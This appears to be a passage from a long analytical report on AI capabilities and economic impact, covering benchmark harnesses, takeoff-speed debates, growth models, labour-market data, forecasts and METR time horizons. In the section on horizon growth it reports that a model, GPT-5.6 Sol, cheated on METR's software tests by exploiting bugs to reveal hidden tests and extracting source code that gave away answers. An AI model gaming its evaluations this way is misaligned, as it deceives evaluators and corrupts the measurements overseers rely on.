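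A change of harness can also raise a model's score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning between moves. The 99.9% run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the new harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports, including TNW's own launch coverage by its own admission, nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

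Log-odds don't help with scores this close to the maximum. Mowshowitz gives 98.6% rather than 99.9% for Astra in the better harness. The two figures differ by 1.3 percentage points but by 2.7 units in log-odds, more than the gain on the Remote Labor Index between October and July. A handful of extra moves could account for this difference.

### The gradual and sudden views

These measurements bear on an older disagreement about how AI will become transformative. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse, because companies competing to make useful systems are unlikely to leave a huge and easy improvement undiscovered until the last moment. He still expected AI to transform the economy within years rather than decades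 once the change began, but he thought less powerful systems would have large effects first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* explains one of his main arguments, which is based on human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar structure, but humans have built cities and spacecraft while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If a modest change in a brain made that much practical difference, a modest change in an AI system might too.

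Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, and that selection improved this skill quickly once it became useful to human ancestors. He argues that AI developers, by contrast, already try to make every model as useful as possible, so each one should capture most of the available gains. This argument is persuasive if developers know roughly what to look for, but less so if nobody knows how to produce some missing ability, such as learning from long experience on the job, that would improve hundreds of kinds of work at once.

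Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction they disagreed on. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. If we treat the two forecasts as representing the two views, this result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's, so someone who had given each view a 50% chance would now give his 67%. But this was only one prediction, and Christiano may have been wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics and still be right that progress would be smooth.

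The views also differ on how much warning people would get. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says in its textbook that continuous progress would make new capabilities more predictable and give governments more time to prepare, even if it was fast. A sudden leap would leave little time between the first signs and the consequences.

Christiano and Yudkowsky differ about professional-level AI mainly in what they expect before a transformative leap. Christiano expects broad competence to come first, with people relying on it heavily well before any system becomes transformative. Yudkowsky thinks this stage is possible but not necessary. He thinks a system could be mediocre at most jobs and then, after one more improvement, be far better than people at nearly all of them.

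The record so far fits the gradual view better. General ability has stayed fairly close to a trend, and models have become useful for some professional work without anything transformative happening first. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his view allows years of steady progress before the leap. It does count against the version in which AI skips professional-level work altogether, and more so with each occupation in which AI reaches that level. No measurement so far counts against a milder version, in which a transformative leap follows within months of broad competence.

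## Professional-level work and transformative AI

Whether a transformative leap follows broad competence depends partly on what "transformative" means. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the usual definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is about effects on the world, whereas professional level, elite expertise and broad competence describe how well a system works. A system could reach any of the three without being transformative, for example if governments banned it or it cost more than the people it could replace.

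Karnofsky gave examples of systems that would qualify as transformative AI. One is a system that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that ultimately causes such a transition. Another is a system that could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.

Other writers also use "transformative" for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, propose three grades, all of which require a practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI mainly changes one sector, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI, the grade that matches Karnofsky's definition, is comparable to the agricultural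 or industrial revolution. AI may already have transformed programming in the narrow sense, but that would be little evidence that it will be radically transformative.

### Two imagined systems

A system that did average professional work in every office job at almost no cost could give any small business a lawyer, an accountant and a designer. It would have broad competence but no elite expertise, so it couldn't replace the barrister whom other barristers consult. It also couldn't lay bricks or bathe a patient. It might not meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs, because most of the world's workers are on farms, in shops and on building sites. It would have a better chance of meeting his condition about wages, because office workers earn more.

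An AI system that made major scientific discoveries but was useless at everything else would fail nearly every task in GDPval. If it found a much cheaper way to store electricity, for example, the discovery would change nothing until people had tested it and built the factories. The system could still be transformative decades later, which Karnofsky's wording allows for.

The second system is important because of what it discovers, not just because it is the best in its field. AlphaGo was also better than any person at Go, but it had little effect on the economy.

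### Why free work may raise output only once

Free office work would be worth less than it sounds if the economy also needs things that AI can't supply. A builder who gets free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers, so ten times as many drawings won't produce ten times as many houses.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily more of one thing makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless without right ones. At 0.5, a 10% fall in one task's price relative to the others increases its use relative to them by only about 5%.

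Suppose that tasks AI can do account for a share *s* of the value of output. Let *a* be the amount of those tasks that gets done, compared with before, and *b* the amount of all the other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output compared with before is:

1 / (*s*/*a* + (1 − *s*)/*b*)

Suppose the share is 30% and the other tasks are held fixed, so that *b* stays at 1. If AI doubles the amount of work done on its tasks, output rises by 18%. Ten times as much work raises it by 37%. If the work becomes free and unlimited, *s*/*a* falls to zero and output rises by 43% (1/0.7 = 1.43), which is as much as an economy growing at 2% a year would gain in 18 years. Once the work is free and unlimited, an even better or cheaper system for the same tasks adds nothing.

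The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Output would rise by only 9% at 0.2, more than quadruple at 0.8, and have no upper limit at one or more. Elasticities estimated from ordinary price changes may not hold when the price of a third of all work falls to nearly zero.

Holding the other tasks fixed is also pessimistic, because people who lose office jobs can do something else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as good at them, *b* would rise by 43% too, and output would roughly double. But an accountant who loses their job may take years to become a competent nurse.

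Output can keep growing if AI takes over more and more tasks. This table holds the amount of other work fixed again:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 30% to 50% increases output by 40%, but raising it from 70% to 90% triples output. The last tasks matter most because they limit total output. Our imagined office system would stop well short of automating them because it can't do physical work.

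Faster research, by contrast, can improve the tasks that AI doesn't do itself. Once AI's own tasks are free, output rises in proportion to *b*. If discoveries raised the yearly improvement in the other tasks from 2% to 6%, those tasks would produce 7.7 times as much after 35 years instead of twice as much. A steady supply of discoveries could therefore change how fast the economy grows, whereas free office work gives it a single boost, however large. But research also has bottlenecks, including slow experiments and clinical trials.

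### Growth estimates a hundred times apart

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by about 0.9% to 1.6% in total over ten years. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI could make GDP grow by 10% to 20% every year. After a decade of 10% growth, the economy would be 159% larger, a gain about a hundred times Acemoglu's highest figure. At 20%, it would be about six times its original size.

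*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates AI's effect on productivity mostly by multiplying four numbers. Acemoglu took about 20% of the economy's tasks as open to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate just under a quarter of those within ten years. He put the saving in labour costs on these tasks at about 27%, and labour makes up a little over half of total costs. The result is a productivity gain of about 0.7%. The estimated GDP gain is higher because firms also invest more.

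Some of these inputs now look low, since they rest on studies of much weaker models. But even much higher inputs don't produce Amodei's figures. Suppose AI could help with half of all tasks, firms automated every one of them, and the saving doubled to 54%. The same multiplication would give about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year. That is still far from 10% a year, although the method becomes less accurate for changes this large.

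Acemoglu and Amodei disagree mainly about what kind of AI exists and how it affects research. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he doubted that it would be large within ten years. Amodei assumes millions of copies of a system better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Each could be roughly right about the system he has in mind.

In the bottleneck model, if automation alone had to produce growth of 10% a year, the share of tasks that AI can't do would have to shrink by about 9% every year, for example from 70% to 27% over a decade. That would mean automating a lot of physical work. China sustained growth of around 10% for about three decades, largely by adopting technology and methods that already existed elsewhere. A country that already uses the best technology can't do that, so it would need AI to supply either the workers or the inventions.

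### Broad automation and automated research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil (2025) argue that AI will mostly supply workers. They are replying to AI executives, including Amodei, who expect the biggest benefits to come from science. Barnett and Erdil point out that research and development explains only a modest part of past productivity growth. Much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. If AI systems can do ordinary jobs, a country can expand its workforce by building more computers and robots, use the extra output to build still more, and grow quickly without any scientific breakthrough.

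They also argue that fully automating research would be harder than its defenders assume. A medical scientist reasons about data, but she also handles samples, supervises staff, applies for grants and persuades hospitals to take part in a study. By the time AI could do all of that, it could probably do most other jobs too, so broad automation would already be well under way.

That second argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for AI research, most of which is done on computers. AI could become transformative through AI research without first being broadly competent, if a system is good enough at that one occupation to help build a better system, which then helps build the next. Growth accounting doesn't rule this out, because it can show what past research contributed but not what a hundred times as much research would achieve.

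Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If each doubling of the total research done so far lets the same chips run 2.5 times as much AI work, the next doubling takes 20% less time, and progress accelerates. If it lets them run only 1.6 times as much, the next doubling takes 25% longer, and progress slows. Nobody knows which case we are in, and the calculation ignores the chips that researchers need for experiments. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once but has not yet seen a sustained doubling of its research speed.

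AI that did professional-level work in every office would be direct progress on the first route. It would help the second only if that work included AI research. In that field, the agents tested so far have been strong at engineering but poor at judging which experiments to trust. Developers are putting the most training effort into programming and mathematics, so the second route could still come first. Each route could also speed up the other, since better AI makes automation easier and a richer economy can pay for more chips.

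### How quickly firms adopt AI

Both routes depend on organisations that may change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and reorganising firms and institutions around those products. They argue that the last step is much slower than the others, and expect it to take decades.

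Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. This change took about forty years, partly because owners had to learn how to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, regulators and professionals will rightly insist on slow and careful adoption.

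Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but doubts that it will take so long. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that businesses are taking up AI faster than any earlier technology. He also expects start-ups to help established firms use it or replace them. Another reply is that AI doesn't need new wiring, because offices already have computers and internet connections. A system that could do a whole job might also need less reorganisation than an electric motor did. A manager could give it the same access and instructions as a new employee, and it could help fit itself in.

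These replies are stronger in some settings than others. A freelancer's client can switch to AI immediately, while a hospital has to deal with regulators, insurers, unions and a twenty-year-old records system. New firms can avoid old computer systems but not licensing laws. The case for slow adoption is also weaker for automated AI research, since a developer can use its own model as soon as it finishes training, though the case applies again when the resulting discoveries leave the laboratory.

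### What has reached output so far

Much of the work that AI could already speed up still shows little sign of AI use. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) present EconEvals, a set of tests covering nearly every US occupation. To estimate how much time AI could save, they had a language model play a worker doing each task. The simulated worker divided the task into steps, then estimated how long each step took and how much of that time a chatbot would save. They counted a task as exposed if the total saving was at least 25%.

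In 46.6% of occupations, at least half of the tasks were exposed. If every task took the same time, a worker in one of those occupations would save at least five hours in a 40-hour week. An older method, in which a model rates tasks against a list of AI abilities, put 68.7% of occupations in this group.

The two methods give different estimates for restaurant hosts, for example. The older one estimated that AI would save hosts 80% to 100% of the time they spend taking reservations. The simulated worker put the saving at no more than 25%, because a chatbot not connected to the restaurant's waiting list can't update it or call the next customer. Across all occupations, the most common obstacle was physical work. Privacy rules and companies' private computer systems were the main obstacles that better organisation could remove.

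Nobody timed real workers, so the estimates could be wrong in either direction. They also cover only chatbots. Agents that can operate other software would probably save more time.

Wan and colleagues then compared the exposed tasks with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found little or no use for 5,681 of 7,159, or 79.4%. That figure probably exaggerates the gap. They counted a task as used only if it made up at least 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude.ai. With 18,796 tasks in the database, the average share can't be much above 0.005%, so a task in a small occupation could miss the threshold even if everyone in that occupation used Claude for it. The data also leaves out ChatGPT and the AI features in office software. A large gap probably remains, because the exposed tasks include common ones such as online merchants' bookkeeping.

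Even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain can fail to reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software developers, and MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck model would predict the 30% rise in releases from a 180% rise in coding if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release, with the rest going to things like design, review and testing. This estimate is only illustrative, because 180% is the top of the range and more code isn't always more useful code. The download results suggest a different bottleneck, which is people's limited time to try new software.

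Firms report a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than the year before. But profit is a poor measure of what AI produces, because a firm whose rivals all use the same AI may have to pass its savings on to customers. Upwork (2026), the freelance marketplace, quotes the economist Nick Bloom as saying that most firms in his survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

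Statistics for the whole US economy don't yet show a transformation either. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is causing explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two strong signs is the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, but it was rising long before ChatGPT, so its continued rise isn't good evidence about AI. Growth in total factor productivity, the output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, was in line with recent years.

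Employment data are more worrying for young people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab used payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed group and risen by 2.0% in the least exposed. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than work with it.

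The cause is still disputed. A Danish study that the lab cites found the same age pattern, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Older workers may also be affected. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an analysis of French job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a research group. Within each sector, vacancies grew more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI, and jobs requiring more than four years' experience did about as badly as those for beginners. Coface doesn't claim to have shown that AI was the cause.

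### The market for freelance work

Freelance marketplaces should show the effects of AI early, because contracts are short and clients can stop buying without dismissing anyone. They also provide a rough check on the Remote Labor Index, since most of its projects came from Upwork. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less. According to the data firm Vollna, new postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation.

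The fall in IT work came before AI could do many complete projects, since the highest score on the Remote Labor Index was still 2.5% in October 2025. This may be partly because clients don't need AI to finish a job alone. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) reports on a survey of US consumers. Of those with a digital or creative job to get done, only 19.1% hired someone, and 57.5% did the job on their own with AI. Many of those who used AI would never have paid a professional, so the survey doesn't show how many jobs freelancers lost. Postings could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

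The marketplaces emphasise that their remaining clients spend more. Fiverr's average spending per buyer rose by 12.9% to $373 in the year to September 2026, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). But its active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million, so total spending must have fallen by about 18%. The average may have risen only because people who used to buy $50 blog posts left. Upwork's total volume fell by only about 4% in the second quarter of 2026.

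In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) examined whether clients still value expertise by following 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, then measured how much the prediction relied on skills, education, work history and ratings, and how much on price. They compared how this reliance changed after ChatGPT's release in categories more and less exposed to AI.

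In the most exposed categories, the combined weight on signs of expertise fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the weight on price rose by about 1.1%. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports more of the results: the advantage of a strong profile in winning contracts had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026, and cheaper freelancers won 3.2% more contracts than expected over the whole period after ChatGPT's release and 7.9% more from mid-2025.

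Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that if AI makes freelancers' work more alike, clients have less reason to pay for the best. AI-written profiles could also explain part of this, because a polished description means less when anyone can produce one. But the weight on reputation, which comes from past clients, fell by about as much as the weight on freelancers' descriptions of themselves, and that fits their explanation better.

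The effects are also much smaller than the word "commodity" suggests, since clients still give expertise more than nine-tenths of its old weight. Siddiq and Zhang had profiles and prices only from March 2026, not from the time of each contract, and they couldn't include people who had closed their accounts. If AI drove many of those people out, the study would miss some of the damage.

AI is also creating freelance work. Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%. Contracts in which professionals combine AI with expertise in an established field grew by 72%, and earnings rose by 22%. Upwork has an interest in reporting good news, but it is unlikely to exaggerate a fall in earnings per contract.

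OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for similar work, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours. AI projects therefore seem to be bigger, but not much better paid per hour.

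### When everyone can get professional-level work

If only one company had a professional-level system, it could charge slightly less than a professional does and keep most of the gain. Once many companies sell similar systems, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. New abilities can still be expensive at first, as Fable 5's were on the Remote Labor Index.

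Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make high prices even harder to maintain. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the best of them about three months behind the best models overall on its Capabilities Index. If the lag stays that short, a company that leads on professional work has only a few months before customers can get something similar for little more than the cost of computing. Open-weight models could also reduce the privacy obstacle in EconEvals, because a hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers instead of sending confidential files to a developer.

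Cheap professional work also lets people do more outside their own jobs. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, looked at ChatGPT messages about tasks that belong to a particular occupation. In 43.5% of them, the user asked about a task from an occupation other than their own. A shop owner who drafts her own contract with AI may not do it as well as a lawyer would, but she may previously have had no contract.

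Economic statistics can miss this kind of benefit or even record it as a loss. If the shop owner used to pay a designer $200 for a logo and now makes one herself with a chatbot, measured output falls by nearly $200, although she still has a logo and can spend the money on something else. She probably will, so output recovers elsewhere, but the figures don't link that spending to AI. The contract she would never have paid for doesn't appear in the figures at all.

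In the bottleneck model, spending on automated tasks falls towards zero as they become free, even though people use more of them. Spending shifts to whatever is still scarce. Something similar happened in agriculture, which once employed most people and now employs a few percent of workers in rich countries, because food became cheap and people didn't want to eat ten times as much. Ordinary professional skill could lose value in the same way, even as society gets far more professional work done. People who supply what AI can't, such as elite expertise, physical care or accountability, could earn more.

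The supply of elite experts could shrink, however. They usually start with the routine work that AI does most cheaply, and there is already less of it for beginners. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's postings in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, according to Huxiu. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. If AI stays at professional level for many years, firms may have to pay beginners to learn routine work that they aren't needed to do.

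## What forecasters expect and why they disagree

Forecasters disagree widely about how long AI will stay at professional level. Their median dates for something like AGI range from 2028 to 2116. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve, but much of it is because they are forecasting different events. Many of the forecasts with earlier dates extrapolate a single measure of progress, the time horizon.

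### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The version METR used until autumn 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are tasks such as looking up a fact. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes one of the longest, a payment-processing program that takes experts almost 24 hours.

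METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours, not five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

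These times could be too short or too long. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter, because the people who gave up might have needed the longest. But the contractors are new to the project, so they need longer than someone who works on it every day. METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, and compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers.

Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

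log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, measured by the time people need to complete it, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model's results. The left side is the log-odds of success, which falls by *b* each time the task's length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model's time horizon isn't how long it can work alone, though people often read it that way. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and got mixed results on the rest.

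### What a 16-hour horizon means at 95% reliability

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. We can use those two points to estimate how long a task the model could do more reliably.

Sixteen hours is 5.2 times as long as 3 hours 6 minutes, or about 2.4 doublings. As task length falls from the longer time to the shorter, the log-odds of success rise from zero (50%) to 1.39 (80%), so each halving adds about 0.59. At that rate, reaching log-odds of 2.94 (95%) takes five halvings from 16 hours, to about half an hour.

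| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last three rows depend on the shape of the curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggests a different shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a half-life of 16 hours, this curve gives 95% success on tasks of about 71 minutes. But it predicts an 80% horizon of more than five hours, well above what METR measured.

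The 16-hour figure is also only a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and success would reach 95% only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. A longer 50% horizon can therefore mean lower reliability on short tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to distrust the bottom of the table. They reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks taking two. A model may therefore be nearly as likely to fail a two-minute task as a 30-minute one. It also follows that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

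### How quickly horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks, put it at 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent horizons.

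By then the test was running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating made the next measurement even less reliable. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs to reveal hidden tests and extracting source code that gave away an answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated these attempts. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

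On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
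|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR's new suite, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time chosen. Suppose Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in spring 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would reach them in late 2027 and around the start of 2030.

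The trend may not continue at either pace. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes part of the recent speed to developers spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets, because that share can't keep rising. Its median forecast nonetheless put AGI only three years away.

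### Forecasts of different events

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes AGI will exist before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, whose median was 2047.

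The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and both depend on specific tests. The first requires a "weakly general" AI to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all of this without being able to do anyone's job. The second requires a harder, two-hour Turing test, strong results on exam questions and programming problems, and enough skill with a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second.

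AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included questions about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when they can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap.

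| What differs between the two forecasts | Earlier median | Later median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: every task or every occupation | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| Metaculus: weakly general or general AI | 2028 | 2032 | 4 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters or experts, same question | 2047 | 2050 | 3 years |

The forecasts range from 2028 to 2116, a spread of 88 years, and two answers from the same survey are 69 years apart. The gap between the forecasts on the two Metaculus questions is easier to justify, because only one of the questions requires a robot.

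The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system wouldn't need to do accounting or law, so someone could expect it within a few years and still agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel about AGI. The project's original model estimated the date from METR's time horizons. Its August 2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

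OpenAI surveyed 101 people in its research division about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The answers were hypothetical, and the question is milder than the automated-coder one, since an automated coder would have to be worth more than all of the company's software engineers.

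A survey's format can distort its results too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a forum post, objects that there was no option for "none of these", so anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had to choose it anyway. The question also asked people to predict how the panel would later judge events, so expecting a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario isn't the same as giving it a 25% chance of happening. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

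Even when a question is carefully worded, the median forecast leaves out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Do horizons carry over to messy work?

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that Kwa and colleagues themselves acknowledge: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. He concludes that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Marcus objects to measuring difficulty in human time at all, since models have failed at things that take a person seconds, such as counting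 the letter *r* in "strawberry".

Marcus's objection is weaker for METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a good guide overall to how hard those tasks are for AI, apart from the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. But their finding doesn't show whether human time is also a good guide for other kinds of task.

Ramez Naam makes a more specific case, using records of real work at AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests. The corresponding estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

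METR agrees that real work is harder. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. The November suite adds some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

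The remaining disagreement is about how fast horizons on messy work are growing. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though from different starting points. If horizons on messy work also double every 3.6 months, agents will close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

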